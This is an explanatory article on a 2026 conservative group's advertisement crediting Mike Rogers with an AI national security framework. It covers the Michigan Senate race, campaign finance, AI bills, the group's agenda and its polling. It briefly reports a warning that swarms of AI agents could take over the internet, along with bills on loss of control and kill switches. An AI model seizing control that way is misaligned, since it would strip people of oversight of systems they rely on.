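# The Alliance for a Better Future's 2026 advertisement for Mike Rogers on AI safeguards in the Michigan Senate race

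## The Michigan Senate race and the AI debate in September 2026

On 18 September 2026 the Alliance for a Better Future (ABF), a conservative advocacy group that says it wants AI safeguards for families, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign in the race for Michigan's open US Senate seat. In the advertisement ABF praised the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, for calling for a national security framework on AI. The group presented the campaign as a contrast between Rogers and his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed. ABF had launched on 23 March 2026 as a coalition of conservative groups and advocates of stronger laws on AI and children's online safety, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

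On 14 September, President Donald Trump, who had endorsed Rogers, called the danger from AI a "hoax". The next day, the Republican Speaker of the House said that AI companies could regulate themselves. That week ABF, a conservative group, was nonetheless presenting AI safeguards to Michigan voters as a point in a Republican's favour.

### The open seat

Gary Peters, a Democrat who first won the seat in 2014, announced in January 2025 that he would not run for a third term. An open seat is usually easier for the other party to win than one with an incumbent running, and Michigan is closely divided. Joe Biden carried the state by 2.8 points in 2020, and Donald Trump carried it by 1.4 points in 2024.

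Rogers served seven terms in the US House of Representatives, from 2001 to 2015. In 2024 he ran for Michigan's other Senate seat and lost to the Democrat Elissa Slotkin by 19,006 votes out of more than five and a half million, about a third of a percentage point. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s endorsement puts Mike Rogers on fast track* recounts that Trump talked Representative Bill Huizenga out of challenging Rogers for the 2026 nomination. On 24 July 2025 Trump gave Rogers his "Complete and Total Endorsement" in a post that Nitzberg (2025) quoted in *Trump-backed Republican who lost 2024 Senate bid scores president's endorsement*. No other Republican qualified for the primary ballot.

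The Democratic primary was competitive. El-Sayed, an epidemiologist, had been health director for Detroit and later for the surrounding county. He ran on Medicare for All (public health insurance for everyone), an end to military aid to Israel, and campaign finance reform, with support from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Haley Stevens, a four-term congresswoman, had the support of the party establishment, including Peters. El-Sayed won the 4 August primary by just under one percentage point. *After losing to Whitmer by 21 points, El-Sayed triumphs in Michigan* (Cappelletti and Ganun, 2026) reports that he led by 14,893 votes out of more than 1.5 million when the Associated Press called the race the next day. Outside groups had spent more than $50 million for Stevens, over $30 million of it from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Her loss despite this very large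 spending advantage is a reason for caution about what a seven-figure campaign could do in Michigan in the autumn.

Both parties thought, with reason, that they could win in November. Axios' *GOP's Senate map gets shakier as Texas, Iowa become toss-ups* (2026) reported that Republicans held the Senate 53 to 47 and that Democrats needed to gain at least four seats for a majority. Losing Michigan would have raised that to five. Michigan was also the only open Democratic seat in a state that Trump had carried in 2024. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, reserved $45 million for the state, more than for any other seat the party hoped to take from the Democrats, according to Rogers for Senate's *ROGERS BOOSTED BY $45 MILLION SLF INVESTMENT*. A campaign's press release is not a neutral source on its candidate's chances, but a reservation of that size is decent evidence that national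 Republicans also thought Rogers could win.

History favoured the Democrats, as Republicans had not won a Senate race in Michigan since 1994 or this seat since 1972. The national mood also helped the Democrats. In late July, Michigan Public's *With just a few primary elections to go, the competitive Senate map* (2026) cited Trump's low approval rating, the war with Iran and frustration over the economy. Republicans replied that voters would reject the socialist candidates then doing well in Democratic primaries. That argument fitted El-Sayed only loosely, as he calls himself a capitalist but shares some positions with the Democratic Socialists of America, such as abolishing the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

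Gibbons (2026), in *Mike Rogers vs. Abdul El-Sayed*, still called the race a tossup on 20 August. Matt Grossmann, a political scientist at Michigan State University, told her that either man might struggle with voters in the middle, Rogers because he had tied himself to an unpopular president and El-Sayed because attacks from the primary might continue to hurt him. Her readers named health care, affordability, the economy and the candidates' attitudes to Trump among the important issues. By the end of the month, El-Sayed led in at least one poll (FOX 2 Detroit, *Abdul El-Sayed leads Mike Rogers in latest poll*, 2026), and he won the election on 3 November.

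### How outside groups pay for advertisements

ABF was an outside group, separate from the Rogers campaign. Federal law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate, but it does not limit how much an outside group may spend independently.

A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided that it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors. A *501(c)(4) nonprofit*, named after a paragraph of the tax code, is an advocacy organisation that may spend some money on elections, as long as they are not its main business. It generally does not have to disclose its donors. The two often work together. When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the nonprofit's own donors can remain anonymous.

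An *independent expenditure* is spending that urges people to elect or defeat a candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign. The spender must report it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so outsiders can use these reports to check a group's public statements about how much it is spending. However, an advertisement that praises a candidate for a policy but never asks for a vote can fall outside the definition.

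### Why AI was in the campaign

Warnings from the AI industry set off the September argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a "swarm" of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the whole internet, perhaps within six months. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described lawmakers responding to a series of such warnings about frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and its risk to national security.

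Trump rejected the premise. He used the phrase "sick conspiracy" as well as "hoax", and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder. He told reporters on 15 September that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies were free to slow down, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

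Other Republicans were less dismissive. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, objected to the word "hoax", although he too wanted the industry to write the first draft of any rules. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at a Washington event for AI safety advocates on the same day as Sanders. A Republican candidate who voiced concern about AI in September 2026 therefore had allies in his party, but the president was not one of them.

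Congress had no agreed plan. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, by the count in Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The ones that Roll Call singled out differ a good deal in what they would do:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".
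- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate dangers such as loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill whose text they had not released.

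All of these proposals have sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support to pass. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution that would reach a vote. Politicians who are "for AI safeguards" might mean very different things: published paperwork, government testing, an off switch, or the voluntary restraint that Johnson had in mind.

"National security" is also a loaded phrase in this debate. Trahan argued that her bill would place responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could watch, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". People who agree that the government should oversee frontier AI can still disagree about which part of the government should do it and how openly. Whether a national security framework counts as a strong safeguard depends on its provisions.

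### Federal preemption

Much of the disagreement in Congress was about *federal preemption*, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Some states had passed AI laws while Congress had not. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Congress could let such laws stand, replace them with a national standard, or override them and put very little in their place. Much of the dispute was over how to tell the last two options apart.

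Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot sensibly build one product under many sets of rules. In January 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Prosperity and the Abundance Institute asked Congress for temporary preemption in a letter published by Independent Women (2026). The signers argued that this would give businesses clarity without locking in permanent rules before anyone fully understood the technology. The Obernolte-Trahan bill takes a similar approach and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

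Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and the clause has reduced support for the Obernolte-Trahan bill among some AI safety advocates. Their worry is understandable, because three years is a long pause for anyone who takes Amodei's six months seriously, and a Congress that has so far failed to agree on rules might fail again when the pause ends. But the bill would require disclosures from every large frontier developer in the country, which no single state's law is certain to do. The White House published its own framework for national AI legislation in March. Axios described it as light-touch and expected Republican infighting to make it harder to pass.

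### What voters cared about

On 17 September, the day before ABF's announcement, Lesniewski (2026) reported in *At the Races*, Roll Call's campaign newsletter, that fears about unregulated AI showed no sign of overtaking the economy as voters' top issue. This was the judgement of campaign reporters, and the newsletter gave no ranking of issues to support it. The judgement fits what Bridge Michigan's readers had told Gibbons a month earlier.

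Still, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll that Lesniewski cited. The two findings are compatible. A person can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still vote based on grocery prices, and a question about risk does not measure how much that belief affects their vote.

Data centres, a more local concern, were the AI issue with the clearest hold on the campaign. Many people blame these large computing sites for higher electricity bills, and a New York Times/Siena poll found 61 percent of likely voters at least somewhat opposed to building them for AI. At the end of August, Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, described the backlash as becoming a defining issue of the midterms. Advertisements about the risks of AI itself were much rarer. Lesniewski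 named one exception, a new spot from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who wanted people to stay in charge of the technology and workers to share in the gains. ABF was therefore taking up a subject that most other campaigns had left alone, either because they had missed an opportunity or because they had concluded from their polling that the subject would not help them.

### The two camps of AI money

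Most of the industry's money came through two rival networks. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* described their finances in June. Leading the Future is a group of super PACs that wants a national approach to AI rules and opposes policies that it thinks would stifle innovation. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million. Public First supports candidates who favour regulation, and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and its affiliated PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Public First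 Action also announced a $15 million project in July to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. ABF was trying to win over largely the same people.

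## What the advertisement says

Breitbart News, a right-wing news site, first reported the ad, as an exclusive. Its report is the most detailed account of what ABF told viewers, and the ad's wording below is as Breitbart reported it. Groups usually give exclusives to outlets they expect to be friendly, so the report is a reasonable source for the ad's wording but a weaker one for whether the ad was fair.

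The ad begins with the idea that AI is moving fast, "maybe too fast", followed by a clip of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. ABF then cites Rogers's years as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee and credits him with calling for a national security framework on AI. Finally, ABF promises that Rogers will make AI safety a top priority. Campaign ads conventionally follow this order, though they are normally about issues like crime or inflation rather than AI.

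These statements are of different kinds, and only some of them are open to checking.

| Part of the ad | Kind of statement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving "maybe too fast" | Opinion, with a hedge | Nothing, as worded |
| Amodei on the speed of AI | Fact (he said it) | The original recording |
| Rogers chaired the House Intelligence Committee | Fact | The record of the House |
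| Rogers has called for a national security framework | Fact about a statement, and a description of a policy | Rogers's own words |
| Rogers will make AI safety a top priority | Prediction | His conduct as a senator |

The ad's running time, the stations or websites that carried it, the dates it ran and the voters ABF wanted to reach are all unconfirmed. ABF went to Breitbart first, which suggests that it wanted Republicans to hear about the campaign, but it may have bought airtime to reach different people.

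### The Amodei clip

ABF announced the ad less than a week after Amodei called for a slowdown. On Saturday 12 September, he published a post on his website asking the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Choe (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that Amodei thought AI might be capable of leading a swarm of agents within six to 12 months if the industry did not slow down. In a television interview that CBS published on the morning of 13 September, he called the exponential rate of AI development a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down," according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

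The clip probably came from the CBS interview, which was on camera, covered the right subject, and came out five days before ABF's announcement. But the phrase "moving too fast" in Breitbart's account is close to the line in CBS's summary, not identical, and ABF could have used another interview. The exact source matters less because Amodei made the same complaint about speed in both the post and the interview. ABF seems to have represented him fairly on that point.

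The ad omits Amodei's proposed remedy. Anthropic was already carrying out one part of it alone, but the other parts needed coordination across the industry and between governments, including authoritarian ones. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

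ABF's ad presents Rogers's national security framework in place of that plan. The two could be compatible, since a government might treat a slowdown as a security measure. But if "national security" means staying ahead of China, it is an argument against slowing down, as it was for Speaker Johnson. Viewers who agreed with Amodei might reasonably have assumed that Rogers wanted the same thing, and nothing in the ad would have corrected them if they were wrong.

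The ad also skips a step in the argument. Joe Benton, who had just resigned from a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". If a company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, but if it continues, it may take part in enormous harm. If Benton is right, the problem requires a rule or agreement that binds all the competitors, because a worried chief executive cannot solve it by being careful. Viewers who accept the clip's premise should therefore want to know what Rogers would require of AI companies, but ABF does not tell them.

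Amodei's warning about his own industry's product is more persuasive because he appears to be speaking against his commercial interest. But he also runs one of the companies competing to develop AI. Jacob Coxon, another researcher who left Anthropic that week, accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic also had a stake in the elections. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its donations to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the pro-regulation network, at $40 million by early November.

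The ad also put Republican viewers in a difficult position, because Trump had endorsed Rogers but dismissed warnings like those of Amodei, the ad's main witness. They had to discount either the president's opinion or Amodei's. Amodei did not endorse Rogers in the clip, although an inattentive viewer could have thought he did.

### Rogers's experience and the promise

Rogers did chair the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence agencies. He held the post for the last four of his 14 years in the House, from January 2011 to January 2015. His opponents accept this. Senate Majority PAC's *Mike Rogers' Support of Corporate Special Interests*, which announced an attack ad from the Democratic super PAC, cited the chairmanship to accuse him of later lobbying for industries he had once overseen.

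Rogers's four years as chairman ended before OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they gave him no experience of overseeing frontier AI. They are good evidence that he understands intelligence agencies and the threats they follow, which is relevant if the worry is foreign hackers or spies stealing AI models. By mentioning the chairmanship just before the AI policy, ABF encourages viewers to treat his authority on intelligence as authority on AI.

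ABF's ad credits Rogers with a *national security* framework, which is easy to confuse with the *national* framework he had also endorsed. In Rogers for Senate's *ROGERS APPLAUDS WHITE HOUSE AI FRAMEWORK THAT ESTABLISHES GLOBAL LEADERSHIP*, he welcomed the Trump administration's proposal as "a consistent, national framework" that would "supercharge innovation" and add safeguards for children. A national framework means one set of rules for the whole country, while a national security framework is about threats to the country and could leave state laws alone. His praise for the White House proposal therefore does not by itself confirm the ad's claim.

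The promise about AI safety can no longer be tested, since Rogers lost. It would have been hard to test anyway, because a senator can have a dozen top priorities and ABF named no bill Rogers would introduce or vote he would cast. "AI safety" is also a loose term. Researchers generally use it to mean preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. A politician could honestly use the term about cyberattacks, scams or children's apps.

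### Where El-Sayed comes in

The parts of the ad described above are all about AI or Rogers. The contrast with El-Sayed comes from the presentation of the campaign. It is unclear whether the finished ad names him, or how much of the comparison is ABF's wording rather than Breitbart's. Without ABF's exact words, it would be a mistake to attribute any specific accusation against El-Sayed to the group.

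A contrast inside the ad would have reached ordinary voters, while one in an announcement would mostly have reached political reporters, donors and people who already follow the race. An ad can also imply a weaker contrast without mentioning the opponent. When an outside group praises one candidate for wanting AI safeguards, viewers may infer that the other candidate does not want them.

That inference would have been a poor one here. At a Michigan State University town hall on 11 September, a week before the announcement, El-Sayed had called for regulating AI companies like public utilities, with partial public ownership (Roth, 2026, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*). ABF could still have argued that Rogers had the better approach, but it would have needed to describe both approaches, and the known parts of the ad describe neither.

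If the ad did leave El-Sayed out, it was mild for this race. Semblen's *Michigan Senate 2026* (2026), a catalogue of the race's advertising, listed $153.3 million in outside spending against El-Sayed, about three times the amount in support of Rogers. It covered 472 ads and found at least one rhetorical technique in 231 of them, most often loaded language or name calling. The Senate Leadership Fund called El-Sayed a "DANGEROUS" choice in one ad. "Maybe too fast" is cautious by comparison, and it may have suited viewers who were uneasy about AI but not ready to believe in a catastrophe.

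### What the ad leaves out

ABF was at least open about its subject. Bellingcat, an investigative news organisation, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the midterms, and Koltai found that ads paid for by the AI industry's super PACs often do not mention AI at all. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah that praised a Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas that called a Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First Action also changed their tone on Trump to suit their audience. Viewers could not tell from those ads that AI policy was the reason for them.

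Viewers would not have learned much about the policy. In the parts of the ad that Breitbart described, ABF does not mention a bill, a government agency, a safety test or any duty on AI companies. ABF could have taken several examples from the bills before Congress and described any of them in a short sentence. Campaign ads are short, and ABF had no recent votes to cite because Rogers had been out of Congress for more than a decade. But "he'll require safety tests" takes no longer to say than "he'll make AI safety a top priority", and it commits the candidate to a specific action.

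Voters also could not easily have learned what the framework involved from a forum or debate that week. Rogers had declined a FOX 2 Detroit forum on 15 September, and Semblen lists the two debates between the candidates on 8 and 21 October. For the first few weeks after the announcement, voters would have had to rely on Rogers's own statements.

The absence of child safety is more surprising. In its launch release, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), ABF said it wanted safeguards to protect "children, workers, and the country". Its launch video showed parents testifying to Congress that chatbots had hurt their children, and in some cases coached them to suicide. The Michigan ad, as far as its text is known, addresses only the last of the three aims. That is consistent with the group's mission, but it omits the issue ABF featured in its launch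 video.

It also seems to go against ABF's own research. The launch release promoted a national poll that the group said showed siding with "Big Tech over families is politically toxic". If ABF believed that, a message about families would have been the obvious choice for a close race, and Rogers had already endorsed safeguards for children when he praised the White House proposal. ABF's reasons are not known, but it most likely built the ad around the candidate and the news. Rogers's best-known qualification was in intelligence, and that week's headlines were about AI agents taking over the internet.

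Of the ad's omissions, state law has the largest consequences for policy. When ABF launched, its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of trying to get Washington to write the rules their way "while eliminating state protections", as Axios reported. ABF had therefore raised the issue of preemption itself, but the known text of the ad does not mention it. A national security framework could operate alongside a law like New York's RAISE Act or replace it, and a Michigan voter could not have told from the ad which ABF was asking them to support.

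## Who the Alliance for a Better Future is

ABF grew out of an earlier fight over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. The ban would also have nullified existing ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

A small group of conservative policy specialists had been organising against the ban in a private Signal chat. They included Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn recalls that supporters of the ban talked about "one national standard" when Congress had no proposal for what the standard would contain. He credits the chat group with a "non-trivial role" in the result, alongside a bipartisan coalition. This is a participant's account, and the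 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of who persuaded whom, because senators often join a side once they see it will win.

The group stayed in touch, and in early September 2025 it held a meeting of what Littlejohn was then calling the "Conservative AI Policy Coalition". The meeting produced the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passed strong protections of its own for families, workers and communities. Until then, the coalition would push for new state laws, such as age limits on AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner).

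The coalition was right to expect another attempt at preemption. Alvarez (2025) writes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, that by 17 November House Republican leaders were considering it again, possibly through the annual defence bill. Trump argued for it on social media the next day.

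By then Littlejohn and his allies had decided that they needed a proper organisation. They planned ABF with Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur active in the movement for children's online safety, and launched it on Monday 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published its AI framework. The framework called for measures to protect children but did not go far enough for many child safety advocates, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*.

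### Leaders and members

Estes is ABF's chairman. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, was Virginia's Secretary of Health and Human Resources under Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican. Littlejohn chairs the policy council, which is meant to develop the group's agenda, and has otherwise returned to his job at American Compass. Their backgrounds are in business, state government and conservative policy. None of the three came to the subject by researching the risks of frontier AI, which Amodei was discussing in the clip ABF used in Michigan.

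In its launch release, the Alliance for a Better Future said that the policy council had representatives from nine organisations. It named five of them:

- The Family Policy Alliance, a Christian conservative group, works with a network of Family Policy Councils that lobby state legislatures.
- The National Center on Sexual Exploitation campaigns against pornography, trafficking and sexual abuse, much of it online.
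- The Institute for Family Studies publishes research on marriage and family life.
- The American Principles Project campaigns on social and family issues, including in elections.
- The Heritage Foundation is one of the largest conservative think tanks in Washington.

Heritage's membership is in dispute. The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage founded, first reported that the think tank belonged to ABF, then added a correction to Mitchell's article saying "Heritage is not part of the Alliance." Axios had listed Heritage as a member on the day of the launch. A week later, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026), published by Fox News, still listed it on the policy council. Both lists closely follow ABF's release, so they are weak independent confirmation. Someone from Heritage may have sat on the council without the institution joining, which would make both ABF's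 wording and the correction accurate. Either way, citing Heritage's support as a sign of ABF's standing among conservatives would be unsafe.

The Family Policy Alliance's involvement is better documented, because its leader described it. In *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids*, DeRoche (2026) promised policy frameworks and advocacy tools that state councils could use in legislatures and schools. He also wrote that AI was exposing adolescents to content about self-harm, suicide and "gender confusion". Most people would agree about the first two, but the third is a social conservative's concern, and many people who want strict rules for AI would object to a safeguard against it. ABF's allies on chatbots and suicide may therefore disagree with it about what else chatbots should be stopped from discussing.

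### What ABF asks for

Littlejohn divides the agenda into three "pillars", the first of which is protecting families. ABF wants accountability from technology companies for the harm their products do to families, more control for parents, and classroom software designed for learning instead of for holding a child's attention. Its supporters cite the example of social media. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator who lost his son to sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), said in the launch release that the country had had more than 20 years to protect children on social media and had "dropped the ball".

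The second pillar is about work. ABF objects that companies ask workers and creators "to train their own replacements" and put the burden of their ambitions on the communities least able to bear it. It wants incentives for AI that adds to what people can do. This pillar is much vaguer than the one on children. ABF does not say in it what the incentives would be, who would pay for them, or what should happen when replacing a worker is cheaper.

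Of ABF's pillars, the third, "American AI the American Way", best explains the Michigan advertisement. It includes protecting the country's "digital borders" from foreign adversaries and stopping "globetrotting billionaires" from building AI that endangers national security for their own profit. ABF was thus treating American AI companies as a possible security threat six months before it praised Rogers for a national security framework.

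In the same pillar, ABF commits to federalism and to subsidiarity, the principle that the most local body able to handle a problem should handle it. A national security framework that overrode state laws would satisfy the rest of the pillar but violate these two principles.

ABF accepts preemption in some cases. Under its founders' slogan, Congress could override the states if it first passed strong protections of its own. The January coalition letter that Independent Women published proposed the reverse order, with a temporary override first and a lasting national policy later. Both sides could truthfully say they wanted a national law that protected the public, but they disagreed about who should bear the risk if Congress never wrote one. Companies would still face many state laws under ABF's approach, while under the letter's approach families in states with strong laws would lose them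 for a time and might get little in return.

### "Pro-innovation" and "pro-family"

ABF calls itself "pro-innovation" as well as "pro-family", and its leaders offer two arguments for why the two go together.

Littlejohn complains that the AI debate has been stuck on whether people are "for or against innovation", a question he thinks serves to discredit anyone who opposes the technology industry. He argues that rules rarely forbid a technology outright and mostly steer it. He compares policymakers to the Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that manages many American rivers. The Corps cannot stop a river, but it can close off some channels so that the water takes a longer and safer way to the sea. Similarly, he argues, if the law makes it unprofitable to build chatbots that keep lonely teenagers talking, the engineers and money behind them will go into something else.

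Estes and Kelly base their arguments on competition. Estes said at the launch that American AI had to be trustworthy to win the race with China, and that the United States could not win "by copying China's values". Kelly told Macias that it was possible to make "great AI with American values, not just Silicon Valley values".

Littlejohn's argument works well for the narrow measures that ABF describes most clearly. An age limit on AI companions would not affect medical research, programming tools or most other uses of AI. The argument works less well for the fears in the first seconds of the Michigan ad. Someone who thinks that AI is moving "maybe too fast" is worried about its overall pace, and restricting a few uses would not slow it much. The competition argument is weaker. Buyers may prefer trustworthy products, but Estes offered no evidence that safeguards for children would help the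 United States build more capable AI than China. A group can also favour such safeguards without believing that they would have that effect.

### The launch poll

ABF released a poll with its launch. In the most quoted result, 77 percent of voters preferred a candidate who wanted safeguards on AI, and 13 percent preferred one who did not. OnMessage Public Strategies, part of a Republican consulting firm, surveyed likely voters across the country from 5 to 9 March 2026. ABF's release did not include the sample size, the margin of error or how OnMessage reached people, and without those details nobody can check ABF's claim that this was "the broadest national polling to date". ABF also claimed in the release that Republican primary voters were especially keen on guardrails, but gave no separate figures for them.

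The wording of the question accounted for much of the result. As ABF described it, one candidate was in favour of AI innovation but also wanted safeguards against misinformation and harmful material, above all for minors. The other said that the United States "cannot place restrictions on AI because it would allow China to get ahead". The first candidate offers both innovation and safety, while the second offers no safeguards and gives only one reason, without mentioning jobs, medicine or cost.

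Few politicians present themselves as the second candidate. Speaker Johnson's September warning about China came fairly close, though he opposed a halt, not every restriction. The White House and Rogers both favoured some protections for children. A harder and more useful question would have offered a choice between a candidate who wanted a single national standard with some child protections and one who wanted to let states go further. That was the real dispute in Congress, and ABF's published results do not cover it.

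Mitchell made the choice even starker in her summary. She said 77 percent preferred a candidate "who protects minors" to one who wanted no restrictions, and she left out innovation and China. ABF's launch video contained a smaller distortion, describing the 83 percent of likely voters who were concerned about AI as 83 percent of Americans.

Other items were even more openly leading. ABF reported that 86 percent agreed that billionaires were "buying off politicians" to say that AI cannot be restricted, and that 87 percent would hold AI companies and their leaders liable if a court found their technology responsible for a child's suicide. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, and it is hard to think of a sympathetic reason to disagree with the one about suicide.

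Even so, a lead of 64 points is too large for the wording alone to explain. In a separate question, likely voters said by 81 to 10 percent that AI companies should have safeguards to protect consumers and children, so most voters probably liked the general idea. It is unknown how large the lead would have been with a fairer question, because OnMessage did not try different wording on half of the sample. Respondents were also choosing between two imaginary candidates who had no party and no position on anything except AI, while voters in Michigan had much more information about their candidates.

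### Legal form, budget and donors

At its launch, ABF described itself only as an "advocacy organization" and did not give its tax status. US charities registered under section 501(c)(3) may not support candidates, so the entity that paid for the Rogers ad was not one. ABF's plan to combine lobbying, public education and some election spending is typical of a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so ABF is most likely one. It could also be a super PAC working alongside a nonprofit. Of these entities, only a super PAC would have had to name its donors.

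ABF announced a budget of "at least eight figures" for 2026, meaning $10 million or more. Axios reported that it would go towards lobbying in Washington and the states and towards advertising and education campaigns. The figure was a statement of intent, made at the group's launch, when it had most reason to look formidable. The election spending that White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, attributed to ABF in four Senate races totals only about $2 million. That total would not include lobbying or issue advertising, so the gap does not prove that ABF fell short, but most of the promised money has not been publicly accounted for.

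ABF named no donors in its release. Kelly complained in the release about technology companies spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on politics, and the launch video blamed "the richest companies in history" for the lack of guardrails, so it is fair to ask who was funding ABF. Undisclosed donors are common on every side of AI politics. The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed out that neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, has to disclose its donors. Without a donor list, nobody outside ABF can say whether its money came from religious conservatives, wealthy people worried about AI, a company with a commercial interest in the rules, or some mixture.

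### Is ABF an ally of Leading the Future?

The evidence is mostly against Gage's (2026) account of ABF. *The AI factions*, her Higher Ground Institute guide to AI politics, came out three days after the election. It describes ABF as "a pro-AI group backing Republicans" and lists it as the "allied conservative group" of Leading the Future, the industry-funded network. If that were right, the Michigan campaign would have been close to a deception, with the industry's friends posing as its critics.

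By Gage's own summary, Leading the Future's backers believe that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. ABF's founders organised to defeat a federal override of state laws, and its chairman rejects the argument that regulation helps China. Mitchell named Leading the Future in the launch report as an example of what ABF was trying to counter. It would be odd for the network to help set up a group whose first public act was to accuse companies like the network's own donors of seeking "legal amnesty".

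People connected with the network were also working in favor of preemption. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future set up Build American AI in 2025 to push for federal instead of state regulation. Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, signed the January letter asking Congress for temporary preemption. ABF's founders had fought that kind of measure throughout the previous summer and autumn.

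The financial records do not show a link either. Citation Needed, White's newsletter, runs a tracker that uses FEC filings, records of transfers between committees and press reports to identify groups that share donors and staff. In July 2026 its list for Leading the Future consisted of that super PAC, two others called Think Big and American Mission, and Build American AI. ABF was on neither that list nor the one for the rival Public First network. Its absence is useful evidence but not conclusive, because ABF had not yet announced the Michigan campaign and a gift between two nonprofits might never appear in an FEC filing. The lists also change. Citation Needed later added Building the Future, a super PAC in favour of data centres that began advertising in October.

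ABF's spending also differed from the network's. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, while ABF spent in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the largest AI super PAC network was spending only modestly before the general election and mostly in safe seats, while ABF put most of its known money into Senate races that its candidates could easily lose. Allies can divide races between them, so this is weaker evidence against an alliance than the dispute over preemption, but it doesn't support the idea of one.

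Gage cited sources for ABF's spending but none for her claim that it was allied with Leading the Future. One of those sources, White, called ABF a "conservative AI group". White used "AI" for groups with very different aims, including the Public First network, so the phrase means that ABF spends money on AI politics, not that it supports the industry. ABF's description of itself may have added to the confusion, since the headline of its launch release included "pro-innovation". The campaign finance tracker that Gage relied on sorts AI super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and puts Leading the Future in the first category. Gage herself warned that the two labels hide the real factions.

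Her guide also had no obvious category for a group like ABF. ABF's views are closest to those of the faction she calls "MAGA Populists", conservatives who distrust Big Tech, but she wrote that this faction had no PAC money in play. Because ABF was a conservative group that was spending money, the "Tech Right" may have looked like the nearest fit. This explanation of the error is a guess, and Gage may have had information about ABF that she did not publish. She asks readers to send corrections.

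ABF also has a similar name to Alliance for the Future, a separate Washington nonprofit whose founders say they came together to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". One of that group's senior fellows signed the January letter for preemption. Anyone searching for ABF's views could easily find the other group's manifesto and conclude that ABF believes the opposite of what Littlejohn wrote.

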